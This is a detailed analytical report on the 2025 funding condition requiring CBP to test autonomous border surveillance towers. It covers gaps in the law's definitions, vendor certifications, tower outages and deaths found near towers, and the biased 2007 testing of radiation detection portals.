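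## The 2025 law that made testing a condition of funding

The autonomy test that four vendors had passed by April 2026 follows from a condition Congress placed on CBP's funding the year before, in section 90004 of Public Law 119-21. President Trump signed this tax and spending law, commonly known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4, 2025. The section gives CBP $6.168 billion, available until September 2029, for cargo scanners, air and marine equipment, surveillance technology and other border work. CBP may not use any of it to buy or deploy towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them "to deliver autonomous capabilities". The quoted wording comes from AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation.

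The condition requires a test, but it also excludes any tower that needs someone to watch its feed, so an ordinary camera tower cannot qualify for this money, whatever its test results.

### How far the condition reaches

CBP can still use its regular annual budget to buy towers that need an operator, because the condition applies only to the $6.168 billion. Some accounts describe the rule more broadly. Santana (2026), for example, wrote in *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* that the law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers.

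The condition also names only the southwest and northern borders. Elsewhere in the section, Congress lists the southwest, northern and maritime borders separately, so the condition probably doesn't cover coastal towers far from Mexico or Canada. That could exempt most of the planned growth, since the 1,497 towers CBP wants to add are for coasts and the sea. CBP intends those towers to be autonomous, but the law may not require it to test them first.

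The word "accepted" is also ambiguous. The sensible reading is that CBP must approve a model, after which it can buy any number of copies. CBP seems to read the law this way, because General Dynamics announced a single certification for its border towers. Acceptance usually means taking ownership, but CBP cannot own a tower before buying it, so under that reading it could never spend the money on a new tower.

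Such a test is closer to a qualification test of the design than to an acceptance test. It cannot show whether a crew has installed a particular tower badly or placed it behind a ridge, so CBP still needs an acceptance test at each site.

### The definition of "autonomous"

Congress defined an autonomous system as one "designed to apply" artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision "or other algorithms" to a set of tasks. The phrase "or other algorithms" covers almost any software, including a simple program that flags differences between one picture and the next. "Designed to" refers to the maker's intention, so a tower designed to be accurate could meet the definition and still perform badly. The funding condition partly addresses this problem, because CBP must accept that the tower can "deliver" what the definition describes.

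The law requires a tower to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time", but does not define any of these tasks. The SBInet requirements used "identify" to mean determining whether an item was a person, a vehicle or something else, which engineers would usually call classification. If the law uses the word the same way, it adds nothing to "classify", and if it means something more, such as telling a smuggler from a hiker, a tower camera probably could not do it. The law also sets no limit in seconds for "real time", although Project 28 had shown that a delay can make a camera hard to steer.

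"Accurately" is the weakest word in the definition. If 40 people and 400 cattle pass a tower in a day, accuracy could mean the share of all 440 that the software labels correctly.

| Tower's behavior | People reported | Cattle reported as people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends many alerts | 38 of 40 | 120 | 72% |
| Sends few alerts | 24 of 40 | 2 | 96% |
| Labels everything as cattle | 0 of 40 | 0 | 91% |

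By this measure, a tower that never reports anyone scores better than one that reports nearly everyone. CBP can avoid the problem by setting separate limits for missed people and false alarms, but the law does not require it to.

Finally, the system must be able to "make operational adjustments", such as turning a camera toward a radar detection, without "active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". ISIS never had this function, and no contract required it, so making it a condition of payment is an improvement. But the definition does not include alerts, so a tower that tracked a group and never notified an agent could still meet it.

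The definition also sets no distance over which a tower must work by itself. Anduril's extended-range tower can detect, classify and track objects beyond 5 miles by itself and as far as 7.5 miles with an operator, according to Smith (2026), in *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal*. If 5 miles is the limit of the software, such a tower can qualify for the money even though it needs an operator for 56 percent of the area within 7.5 miles.

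### What Congress left to CBP

CBP chooses the pass mark and the test conditions, so it could test in the hills during a summer storm or on a flat range on a dry afternoon. It also chooses the testers, and its program office has a reason to want vendors to pass because it wants to put up more than a thousand towers. CBP does not have to publish the results, which makes it hard for Congress or a losing vendor to find out how demanding the test was.

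The law does not limit the number of attempts. A poor tower with a 20 percent chance of passing each test has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). A pass therefore needs to come with a record of any earlier failures.

CBP also does not have to repeat the test after a software update. Anduril's extended-range tower passed a CBP acceptance test in November 2024, eight months before the law. The company then added engineers to the team refining the tower's long-range autonomy, according to the announcement in HSToday. The towers that Anduril began delivering under its December 2025 order may well run software that differs substantially from the version CBP tested.

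It is reasonable to leave figures out of a statute, because Congress cannot easily revise them and, as SBInet's 95 percent threshold showed, a figure chosen before anyone has measured performance may be unrealistic. Congress could have avoided these problems by requiring CBP to set its own figures before the test, publish them with the results, and repeat the test after major updates.

### The law's four tasks and the program's three parameters

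The tower program already had three key performance parameters, for detection, availability and data transmission. They match the law's definition at only one point.

| Function | Named in the law's definition | Key performance parameter of the tower program |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes | Yes |
| Identify | Yes | No |
| Classify | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | No |
| Be working when needed (availability) | No | Yes |
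| Send data to agents (data transmission) | No | Yes |

The law therefore covers the classification errors that the parameters leave out, but a tower could pass the autonomy test and then be out of order for a third of the year. CBP needs a tower to do all six things at once, which means testing them together.

Failing the autonomy test also has milder consequences than missing a key performance parameter, because the tower loses access to only one source of money.

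### From one approved vendor to several

Within days of the signing, a CBP spokesperson confirmed that Anduril was the only approved vendor of border towers under the new law, as The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* reported. CBP could hardly have designed and run a new test that quickly, so it presumably relied on earlier ones, such as the November 2024 acceptance test, which testers planned before the legal definition existed.

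In September 2023 CBP had already given Anduril's main rivals, Elbit Systems of America, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) and Advanced Technology Systems, a contract that let them compete for tower orders worth up to $1.8 billion. But they could not get orders paid for with the new money unless CBP approved their towers.

GDIT presented new autonomous towers in March 2026 (ASDNews, *GDIT Unveils New Autonomous Surveillance Towers to Strengthen Border Security*, 2026). Six weeks later, on April 22, it announced that CBP had certified them (Intelligence Community News, *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*). CBP also ordered relocatable towers from the company (ExecutiveBiz, *GDIT Secures Potential $115M CBP Contract to Supply Autonomous Surveillance Towers*).

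Elbit's position is less clear. In ASDNews' *Elbit America Brings Proven Counter-Intrusion Systems to U.S. Southern Border* (2025), the company said it had begun putting up "autonomous" long-range towers around Del Rio, Texas, in July 2025, the same month CBP named Anduril as the only approved vendor. Both statements could be true if CBP paid for the Del Rio towers with older money and Elbit was using "autonomous" in its own sense. In July 2026 Elbit Systems announced new CBP awards worth more than $370 million, with work to run until May 2029. The company had not disclosed what the contracts covered, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit secures $370 million deal to strengthen US border security*.

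| Company | Status under the law | Orders announced since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Approved by July 2025 | $363 million, December 2025 |
| GDIT | Certified by April 2026 | $71 million, rising to as much as $115 million |
| Advanced Technology Systems | No certification announced | Up to $114.7 million, May 2026 |
| Elbit | No certification announced | More than $370 million, July 2026, contents undisclosed |

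CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, said four companies had passed but did not name them. The likeliest candidates are Anduril and the three contract holders. HigherGov lists three bids for the Advanced Technology Systems order, which fits a competition among the contract holders.

Anduril's order costs at most $1.8 million per tower, about twice what CBP planned to pay for a standard tower in 2021. By June 2026 the company had delivered more than 40 of the towers and was building more than 15 a month, Defense Daily reported.

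### What CBP has disclosed about the test

No test plan, pass mark or score from the autonomy test appears to be public. GDIT said its certification "validates" that its towers meet the law's funding requirements, but gave no results. Scott's remark that agents and outside validators take part is the most informative statement so far. Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, *CBP defends border wall progress and autonomous tower testing, cites drug‑interdiction gains*, also reports that CBP uses third-party validation.

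An outside validator can still depend on the agency or the vendor. DHS has a stricter category, the independent test agent, which may be a government body or a company. Under the department's November 2024 test policy, as GAO describes it, the agent must be independent of the program, its manager, the end users and the developer. Border Patrol agents are end users, so they can judge whether an alert is useful but do not count as independent. Scott did not say whether the validators met this standard, or whether they designed the test or only observed it.

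FedScoop also reported that CBP wanted to connect all the towers to one central system. If the planned second round of testing was mainly meant to check that connection, it would provide little information about how many people a tower misses.

The autonomy test also seems to be separate from the program's testing of its three parameters. Unless that testing has begun since GAO's last report, CBP has ordered hundreds of towers after testing their autonomy but before testing the newest ones for availability under the combined program.

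### More towers and less oversight

CBP plans to have about 2,300 towers by March 2034. GAO gives two figures for the number already deployed, 803 and 830, in the same two-page assessment. The plan uses 803, since 1,497 more towers would bring that to 2,300. The two figures may come from different dates, or someone may have swapped two digits. The White House budget request for fiscal year 2027 describes a network of 890 autonomous towers, including 95 still to be built, which implies 795 existing towers.

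Reaching 2,300 on time would take about 190 new towers a year, twice the number in that request. CBP expects about $1 billion from the 2025 law to pay for both new towers and upgrades to old ones. EFF, which opposes the expansion because the towers also monitor homes and school playgrounds, gives $1 billion as the cost of the expansion. The full cost will probably be higher. At the price of Anduril's latest order, 1,497 towers would cost about $2.7 billion, though maritime towers may be priced differently.

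CBP is fitting older towers with new radars, cameras and power equipment. Officials told GAO that these upgrades and a better supply of spare parts had improved availability since February 2025. The law's condition covers buying and deploying towers, but it is unclear whether CBP must test an old tower again after adding autonomous software to it.

While the program was growing, DHS reduced its oversight of large purchases. In October 2025 it decided to dissolve the Office of Program Accountability and Risk Management, which had run the department's reviews of major programs and judged whether they had breached their baselines. In the memorandum closing the office, DHS said it wanted to reduce redundancy and make oversight more efficient. In January 2026 officials told GAO they were unsure which office would now determine whether programs had breached their cost and schedule goals. They expected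 each agency to be mainly responsible for overseeing its own requirements, which for the towers means CBP.

DHS had already suspended its Joint Requirements Council, which reviewed requirements across the department, in August 2024 on instructions from Congress. It planned to run the replacement process from the office that it later dissolved. In November 2025 DHS also withdrew the 2018 manual that explained key performance parameters. By May 2026 the department's chief procurement officer was setting up a division to manage acquisition programs, which had been one of the dissolved office's jobs.

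The department's case for the change has some support. GAO removed DHS acquisition management from its high-risk list in 2023, and the old office did not stop the tower program from operating for three years without an approved baseline. But that office was part of the system that earned the improved rating. The 2024 policy still sets out a role for the director of test and evaluation, who could provide an outside check on the autonomy test, though nothing public shows that the director has reviewed it.

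CBP officials have also proposed dropping the affordability analysis from the towers' baseline to make the baseline easier to approve. The program would set a total number of towers and a completion date, then adjust the types and yearly numbers of towers to fit its budget. That flexibility would help if Congress changed the funding again. But officials already say that maintaining the towers will cost more than they have planned for, a shortfall that an affordability analysis should expose.

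### Whether the law favors one company

The Intercept wrote that the definition "reads like a description of Anduril's product". Dave Maass of EFF told the publication that the wording appeared to give the company an exclusive license. The article also pointed out that Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens worked on Trump's transition team in 2016 and that another co-founder, Palmer Luckey, has hosted fundraisers for Trump. FedScoop reported that DHS's chief information officer, Antoine McCord, is a former Anduril employee.

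These connections are a good reason to look closely at the law, but they do not show that Anduril influenced its wording. Any general description of an autonomous tower would resemble the product of the company that first sold CBP large numbers of them. Maass told The Markup in 2024 that other vendors were trying to catch up with similar capabilities. A definition meant to exclude them permanently would probably have specified a feature they could not copy, but this one allows any algorithm.

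The critics were right about the law's immediate effect, but it gave Anduril a head start of some months rather than a lasting monopoly. Anduril received its $363 million order in December 2025, when no other vendor is known to have qualified. Since then, CBP has announced or awarded up to about $600 million in orders to the other three companies, though Elbit's share may include more than towers.

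Defenders of autonomous towers argue that the towers keep agents in the field instead of in front of screens. Past experience supports this, since a single ISIS dispatcher once had to watch 32 cameras. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *One Year Later* (2026) goes further and credits the law with helping to secure the border. That claim is weak evidence for the towers because, as Santana reported, crossings had begun to fall before Trump returned to office, and his wider immigration crackdown deterred many people from trying to cross.

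The defenders can also point to the rivals' certifications as a sign that the market is open. But if several companies qualified within about nine months, either they caught up quickly or the test was easy. GDIT promised in 2024 to build a laboratory for developing and testing its towers, so it may well have been ready. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside CBP and the companies can tell which explanation is right.

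A performance requirement would have addressed much of the criticism from both sides. Congress could have told CBP to buy only towers that reported a set share of walkers with limited false alarms and operator time. An autonomous tower would have had a large advantage under such a rule, but it would have had to prove its performance. CBP could also have bought an operator-run system for a town, where Border Patrol officials have said that radar may struggle. Josh Sewell of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Santana that he wanted more "robust evaluation" of border technology. CBP rejected his charge of weak oversight and pointed to the mechanisms it already has.

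In 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee drafted text for a second budget reconciliation bill, a type of spending bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The draft would provide another $3.45 billion for border technology. It repeats the 2025 condition and definition word for word, without adding a detection rate, false alarm limit or retest. It is unclear whether Congress enacted the draft.

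## Outages and deaths near towers already in service

By 2026 CBP had about 800 towers in the field. Evidence of how they perform there comes partly from the agency's accounts of breakdowns and partly from journalists who compared the towers' locations with where people had died.

### A third of the camera towers out of order

Harff's *New AI surveillance towers from General Dynamics deployed along US-Mexico border* reports that more than 30 percent of camera towers were out of order in 2024, according to internal Border Patrol memos. The figure covers the remote video towers, the Border Patrol's main video system, and is not evidence about Anduril's towers.

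An outage on this scale matters more than most of what a detection test measures. Suppose operators spot 90 percent of the people who pass a working camera. With 30 percent of the cameras down, they spot 63 percent of everyone who passes (0.9 × 0.7), and fewer if smugglers learn which cameras are down. The combined tower program now requires 94 percent availability, which allows about 22 days of downtime a year. If 30 percent of the cameras are down on a typical day, the average camera is down about 110 days a year.

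A government official blamed the outages on outdated equipment and unfinished repairs. GDIT, which says it has put up 203 towers on the northern and southern borders, did not dispute the reports. The company told Harff that towers in harsh places need regular maintenance and that it had no contract to monitor or maintain them in 2024.

A camera that fails in its eighth year may have worked perfectly when CBP accepted it, so the contract can address such failures better than the acceptance test can. A company has a much stronger financial reason to make parts easy to replace if its pay depends on how many hours the towers work rather than only on delivery. CBP took a partial step in this direction by buying seven years of maintenance along with the Integrated Fixed Towers.

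CBP officials credit upgrades and spare parts with improving availability since February 2025. Their claim is plausible, because these changes would address the causes the official gave. But CBP has not published availability figures by month and tower type. People outside the agency also can't look up whether a particular tower was working on a particular day, which makes it much harder to explain a death nearby.

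### Matching remains with towers

On April 8, 2024, José Morales Bernal, 31, walked into southern New Mexico within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Landfill workers, not Border Patrol agents, were the first to spot him. His body lay 360 feet from the closest tower, and an autopsy attributed his death to environmental exposure. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with his case. It is the main article of "Dying on Camera", an investigation that MIT Technology Review and the Times of San Diego published in September 2026.

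MIT Technology Review compared nearly 4,000 sites where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 towers. It counted more than 1,050 people who died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one such death within range. The count includes more than 110 people who have died within range of Anduril's autonomous towers since 2021, and others who died near towers from Elbit and General Dynamics.

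Roughly a quarter of the deaths in the data, or about 95 a year, were therefore within range of a tower. The Border Patrol recorded an average of 359 deaths a year in the southwestern borderlands from fiscal year 1998 to 2021, according to The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants*. That average probably understates the toll, since it is based on the bodies people have found.

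The figure for Anduril does not show how the company ranks against its rivals, because its towers have stood for fewer years, their number has grown quickly, and CBP put them in different places from theirs. Nobody knows how many people walked past each tower, which a fair comparison would require.

Much of the effort over the 15 months went into collecting the deaths, because no single agency records them all. The journalists described their sources in MIT Technology Review's *How we made the first comprehensive map of deaths* (2026). The aid group Humane Borders supplied more than 1,700 cases from Arizona, and No More Deaths supplied nearly 1,000 from California, New Mexico and a few counties in Arizona and Texas. Texas has no shared public record and leaves each county to investigate its own deaths, so the journalists asked the sheriffs of 17 counties for files. Fourteen sent usable files,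 totaling more than 4,000 pages, which added over 1,500 cases. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300.

CBP does not publish a full map of its towers either. The journalists used EFF's map, which the group compiles from public records, satellite images and road trips, and checked each tower's coordinates against satellite images. They then searched older images to find out when each tower first appeared, so that they would not link a tower to a death that happened before it was built.

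Dating the deaths was harder. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, advised the journalists on how to estimate the time of death from descriptions of a body and its surroundings. The journalists then used the terrain to estimate whether a hill would have blocked a tower's view of each spot. They concluded that most of the deaths were not in blind spots.

### Advertised range and real coverage

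The count depends on the range that a manufacturer or agency advertises, and the history of these towers is a reason to distrust such figures. SBInet's radar reached only half of its required range in tests. GDIT told Harff that its new towers can monitor 6 to 10 miles of terrain, depending on the landscape. A circle with a radius of 10 miles has nearly three times the area of one with a radius of 6 miles, so the choice of figure could greatly change the number of deaths counted as "within range."

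The date a tower was installed and the date of a death are both estimates. If a tower is missing from a November satellite image but present in one from the following March, the images don't show whether it was there when someone died nearby in January. Skeletal remains make the problem worse because the time of death may be uncertain by months or years. These errors could make the death count too high or too low.

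The terrain analysis examines the place where a person died, but the tower's best chance to detect that person came earlier, while the person was still walking. The radar detects movement, so the software may never point a camera at someone who has collapsed or crawled under a tree for shade. A tower with a clear line of sight to the body may not have had a clear view of the person's route, and a person may cross open ground in full view of a tower for an hour and then die behind a ridge.

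The count also appears to be too low. EFF had mapped about 600 towers when CBP had about 800, so the journalists could not count deaths near the other 200 or so. They also left out deaths whose records gave no precise location, and some of the dead have never been found. MIT Technology Review's *4 ways to address the failures we found* (2026) describes the total as an undercount for reasons like these.

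The journalists' count understates the number of deaths within the towers' advertised range. As a count of missed detections, it could be too high or too low, and the journalists did not present it as one. They wrote that records cannot show whether the government saw a given person and failed to intercept them or never saw them, because the Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts it received around the time of a death.

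The main finding holds even if half of the 1,050 deaths have an innocent explanation, such as a blocked view or a tower that was not yet there, because more than 500 people would still have died where CBP had paid for equipment meant to find them. Morales Bernal's case is hard to explain by range, at least. If the nearest tower was the standard 33-foot model, a camera on top would have needed to tilt only about five degrees below horizontal to point at the place where he lay.

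### Otay Mountain

The Otay Mountain Wilderness, east of San Diego, is one of the most heavily watched stretches of the border. Several of the more than 120 towers along the California border overlook it, and trail cameras, buried sensors and drones add to the coverage. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) follows the case of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed there on September 14, 2025. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked, and in the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. Her remains were collected about two weeks later.

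One General Dynamics tower stood a mile from her, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away on the other side of a hill. CBP has said a standard Anduril tower's radar can pick up a person at up to 1.5 miles. By range alone both towers should have reported her, but the hill would probably have hidden her from the Anduril tower. A count by advertised range contains errors of this kind, which is why the terrain analysis was worth doing.

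The Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases in four years in which someone found remains within range of a tower in the area. A separate terrain analysis by MIT Technology Review suggested that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places, or about 70 or more. Blocked views do not explain the deaths in those cases, so they most deserve a check against CBP's own records. One person could check them in a few months.

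### Four failures that look the same from outside

Perlmutter wrote that so many deaths near cameras mean either that the system did not detect these people or that it detected them and officials did not respond. A failure to detect can result from at least three faults, each with a different remedy.

| Failure | Record that would reveal it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The tower or its data link was down | Maintenance and fault logs | Repairs, spare parts |
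| The tower was working but did not detect the person | Stored radar data and video with no track where the person walked | Another tower, a better site or sensor |
| The software tracked the person but labeled them as something else | A track with the wrong label, and its picture | Retrained software, a different threshold |
| The software sent a correct alert but nobody reached the person | Alert log and dispatch records | More agents on shift, faster alerts |

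The first three look the same to an agent in a truck, because the phone stays silent. A relative, a sheriff or a journalist cannot tell any of the four apart.

There is some evidence of each of these failures. The 2024 memos document the outages. Current and former agents and officials told MIT Technology Review that towers had failed to capture crossings, that algorithms had labeled groups of people as cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. The same shortage of agents had already occurred at McAllen in 2019.

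The remark about cattle is the most relevant to acceptance testing because it concerns the software's central decision. Agents are well placed to notice such errors when they look at the pictures behind the labels, but they may miss others, and the article gives no error rate. A few mislabeled groups a year would be a nuisance, while one group in ten would be a reason to stop buying towers. If the fault appears only when several people walk close together, a test with people walking alone would miss it.

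Which failure dominates also matters, because a death toll alone is a poor measure of a tower's quality. In the invented example below, 10,000 people walk past each of two towers. The good tower reports 95 percent of them and the poor one 60 percent. Agents reach 90 percent of the people each tower reports.

| | Good tower | Poor tower |
|---|---|---|
| People the tower misses | 500 | 4,000 |
| People the tower reports but agents do not reach | 950 | 600 |
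| Total not reached | 1,450 | 4,600 |
| Deaths, if one in 500 of those not reached dies | About 3 | About 9 |

The poor tower has about nine deaths nearby, three times as many as the good one, but a good tower on a route with three times the traffic would also have about nine, and nobody counts the traffic. The towers differ more clearly in the share of deaths that follow an alert agents did not or could not answer in time, which is about two-thirds near the good tower and 13 percent near the poor one. CBP could calculate this share from its own logs without knowing how many people had crossed, so it is a more practical measure than a detection rate for real crossers.

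### How Anduril and CBP replied

Anduril told MIT Technology Review that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection, which is correct. It also said that CBP operates the towers after delivery, but this is incomplete, because the towers' decisions come from software that Anduril continues to update. If a tower labels a group of people as cattle, CBP cannot retrain the model by itself.

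Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said the towers use artificial intelligence to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and then alert agents. She said the agency evaluates the technology on detection, coordination of responses, agent safety and mission outcomes, but she gave no results for any of these. The criteria are sensible, and the first two roughly distinguish failures to detect a person from failures to respond to an alert.

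The journalists sent detailed questions before they published. In their view, neither Anduril nor CBP addressed the substance. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit did not reply. Border Patrol officials in Big Bend, Texas, approved a visit in July 2026, but DHS headquarters refused it. An agency could publish a yearly total of deaths sorted by cause of failure without raising the security concerns that may justify keeping reporters away from its equipment, and without giving smugglers a list of blind spots.

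### Records that CBP keeps and records it deletes

No rule requires CBP to compare a death with the records of nearby towers, and the agency has no process for doing so. Sources told MIT Technology Review that CBP had never audited the deaths near its towers, although it had been able to since at least 2015. By the journalists' count, an audit would have covered about two cases a week across the whole border.

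CBP typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Some of the bodies near towers lay unnoticed for weeks or months, and by then the video of the person walking was gone. Gómez Hernández's remains came in before the 30 days were up, so an investigator who acted then would have had about two weeks to save the recordings.

Keeping all footage for longer would also mean storing more video of people who live near the border, because the same cameras record them. A narrower rule would probably be enough. CBP could keep alert logs and fault logs for years, since they contain no pictures of anyone's home. It could hold video whenever a family, a consulate or an aid group reports someone missing in the area, since the Border Patrol already has staff in each sector who handle these reports. CBP has already made an exception to its short retention limits for the pictures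 it uses to train the software.

The Border Patrol's records of deaths have improved somewhat. In 2022 GAO recommended that the agency record deaths identified by outside bodies such as medical examiners. The agency revised its guidance and worked with those bodies, and GAO now considers the recommendation carried out, according to its *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026). MIT Technology Review relied on GAO's earlier findings when it criticized gaps in the agency's death records, so part of that criticism may be out of date. But No More Deaths, in its *US-Mexico Border Death Database*, which covers 1998 to October 2026, calls the two Border Patrol datasets it draws on "very flawed".

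The Border Patrol's reports to Congress omit deaths outside a "target zone", which began in 2017 as 45 counties on or near the Mexican border. Some sectors use separate software to track cases outside the zone.

In March 2026 the agency replaced its old tracking system with a new application inside the tool that agents already use to record tracking work and sensor activations. This could make the missing check much easier. If deaths and sensor activations are in one tool, a clerk could search for every activation within a few miles in the days before a person died. GAO did not report that the Border Patrol plans to do this. Training on the application was voluntary, and in April 2026 officials were still working to make sure agents entered complete data.

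The Border Patrol was also due by September 2026 to finish assessing its program for preventing deaths. It planned to compare the program's written procedures with what staff do, and to design a study of outcomes later. The comparison would be useful for checking whether coordinators file their reports properly, but it would not show why a tower failed to bring help to someone.

### Do towers lead to more arrests?

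Border officials blame smugglers for the deaths and argue that surveillance is needed to find and save people, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. In fiscal year 2024, the Border Patrol responded to 3,302 rescue events and rescued 5,679 people. It linked 70 rescues to its rescue beacons, which people in distress can activate in remote areas, but GAO gave no equivalent figure for towers. That figure would be the most direct evidence for the officials' argument, and the Border Patrol should be able to produce it.

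Arrests are no better documented. GAO found in 2017 that agents did not reliably record which equipment had helped with each arrest, and agents later told MIT Technology Review that doing so was still a low priority. This is understandable, since an agent at the end of a shift gains nothing from filling in the field correctly.

A DHS-funded study found "strong evidence" that the Integrated Fixed Towers had a negative effect on apprehensions, Harff reported. An official said that people would often walk around the towers. If so, total apprehensions may have fallen less than the finding suggests. Suppose agents arrest 100 people a month in each of two neighboring zones, and CBP then puts towers in the first. Some crossers move to the second zone, so arrests fall to 80 in the first and rise to 120 in the second. A researcher who uses the second zone as a comparison would conclude that the towers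 had reduced arrests by 40, although the total had not changed.

Arrests can also fall either because fewer people try to cross or because more get through. An independent count of crossers would show which happened. Agents can get one from footprints on dirt roads, which they smooth by dragging tires behind vehicles. Dave Maass of EFF, who regards the towers as "a theatrical system", told Harff that this old method was among the agency's most dependable techniques. It misses people who cross on rock or brush out their tracks, but it is a useful check because those errors don't depend on whether a tower is working.

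### Routes that move away from the towers

According to Coda Story, a 2019 peer-reviewed study by researchers at the University of Arizona and Earlham College found that southern Arizona's surveillance network, including its towers and ground sensors, had forced migrants onto routes with a greater risk of dehydration and heat exposure. The Conversation also reported that research on the locations of human remains shows that towers have pushed travel beyond their detection zones.

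Sam Chambers, a geographer who co-wrote the study, had previously used mapping software to study elk migration. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the method models how terrain, weather and man-made features affect the way people move through a landscape. A researcher can then compare the predicted routes with the places where people died before and after a tower went up.

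A tower is rarely the only thing that changes, and new fences, more patrols or a smuggling group's decisions can also move a route in the same years. Remains may be found long after the person died. The study is therefore better evidence that routes and surveillance changed together than of how many deaths the towers caused. But there is little doubt that towers divert crossers, since both an official and Anduril's Steckman have said that crossers go around them.

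An acceptance test cannot measure this effect, because the testers decide where the walkers go. Measuring it would take years of data on crossings and deaths over a wide area, starting before the towers go up. CBP could have begun collecting this data around the 53 miles of SBInet.

Shifts in routes also make it harder to judge the towers by the deaths near them. About three-quarters of the deaths in the MIT Technology Review data lay outside the advertised range of every tower the journalists had mapped. Much of that is because the border is long and the towers cover only part of it, but some of those people may have been there to avoid a tower. If CBP ever sets a target for reducing deaths within range, it could meet the target either by responding better to alerts or by driving people a few miles farther into the desert.

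## Radiation detectors at ports and a test the vendors could prepare for

A border tower's misses are hard to count because nobody controls who walks past it. A radiation detector at a port is easier to test because every truck drives through it, and testers can load a truck with the material they want the detector to find. Even so, GAO judged that DHS ran a biased test in 2007 of the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, a detector whose software identified radioactive material in cargo.

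### What the portal had to do

CBP checks nearly all trucks and shipping containers for radiation as they enter the country. Each passes between two upright panels made of a plastic that reacts to radiation. The panels cannot identify the source, so harmless cargo that gives off some radiation, such as granite, ceramic tile and kitty litter, can set off the alarm. When that happens, officers send the truck through a second portal and then use a handheld device to identify the source. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, harmless cargo set off up to about 600 alarms a day, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009).

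CBP could make the portals less sensitive, but they would then miss dangerous material more often. Highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, gives off so little radiation that modest shielding can hide it.

The new portal was designed to avoid this trade-off. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the portal's software compared the pattern it measured with a library of known patterns. DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which ran the program, expected this to spare harmless trucks a second inspection. In July 2006 the office gave Raytheon, Thermo and Canberra contracts worth up to $1.2 billion. GAO later estimated the lifetime cost at $822,000 per portal, compared with $308,000 for the old type.

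### The condition Congress set

In October 2006, GAO reported that the office's case for buying the portals relied on assumptions about how well they would work rather than on test results. The same month, Congress barred DHS from spending that year's money on full-scale purchases until the Secretary certified that the portals would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". The condition was in the department's appropriations act, Public Law 109-295, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*.

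Congress renewed the condition every year while the program lasted. From the 2008 act on, it required separate certifications for the first screening of all trucks and for the follow-up inspection. It also told the Secretary to consult the National Academy of Sciences. Unlike the 2025 condition on tower funding, this one required a comparison with existing equipment, but Congress never defined "significant".

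### The 2007 tests in Nevada

The office hoped for certification by June 2007 and ran the main tests at the Nevada Test Site that February and March. Before the formal tests, it ran preliminary ones with the same radioactive sources and shielding, then let the vendors adjust their portals. GAO told Congress in September 2007 that this had made the portals look better than they were, as its *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) recounts.

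Suppose smugglers could use 50 combinations of material and shielding, and the test covers five. A portal initially identifies the material 60 percent of the time in every combination. The vendor then tunes the software until the portal reaches 95 percent on the five tested combinations, while the other 45 stay at 60. The portal scores 95 percent in the formal test, but its average across all 50 is 63.5 percent. Training a machine-learning model on its test data inflates its score in the same way.

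Vendors have to calibrate a detector with some radioactive source, and the adjustments may have improved performance on other materials too. But the formal test could not show whether they had, because it used only materials the vendors had already seen. There was some reason to doubt that they had, because Sandia National Laboratories tested the portals separately, without telling the vendors or operators what was in the containers, and found that performance varied with the composition of the plutonium.

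The comparison with the old equipment was also unfair. The testers did not follow CBP's standard procedure for the handheld devices, under which officers can send an unclear reading to the agency's scientists. Using the old equipment badly in a test can make a new machine seem to bring a significant increase in effectiveness.

An independent team that DHS asked to review GAO's criticism found no bias in the results, though it called parts of the testing "not ideal". Sandia found that the reported results matched the data. GAO answered that it had objected to how the office collected the data. That is the more serious problem because the vendors had prepared for the test, so even accurately reported results overstate how well the portals will perform on unfamiliar cargo.

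The office also ran a second series of tests, with only one to ten runs per case so that it could try more materials. This was a sensible way to find weaknesses in the software, and the test plan stated that the results would not support a purchase decision. At the September 2007 hearing, however, the office's director said the Secretary could consider them.

The samples were too small for that. One portal identified a source in half of its runs, but its true rate could have been between about 15 and 85 percent. Even five successes in five runs would have shown with confidence only that the true rate was at least about 60 percent.

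As DHS pointed out, the office's report had disclosed the small samples near the beginning, but its conclusions often ignored them. The summary also claimed that the portals could identify sources inside almost all but the thickest shielding tested, without mentioning that all of the shielding was light.

### A stated standard and a better test

In July 2008, DHS finally defined a significant increase, in a memorandum of less than two pages.

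| Stage | What is in the cargo | What the new portal had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Detect it at least as often as the old portal, and highly enriched uranium more often |
| First screening | The same, among naturally radioactive goods | Detect and identify it more often than the old equipment |
| First screening | Medical or industrial sources | Detect them at least as often |
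| First screening | Only naturally radioactive goods | Send at least 80 percent fewer trucks to inspection |
| Follow-up inspection | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Misidentify it no more than half as often as the handheld device |
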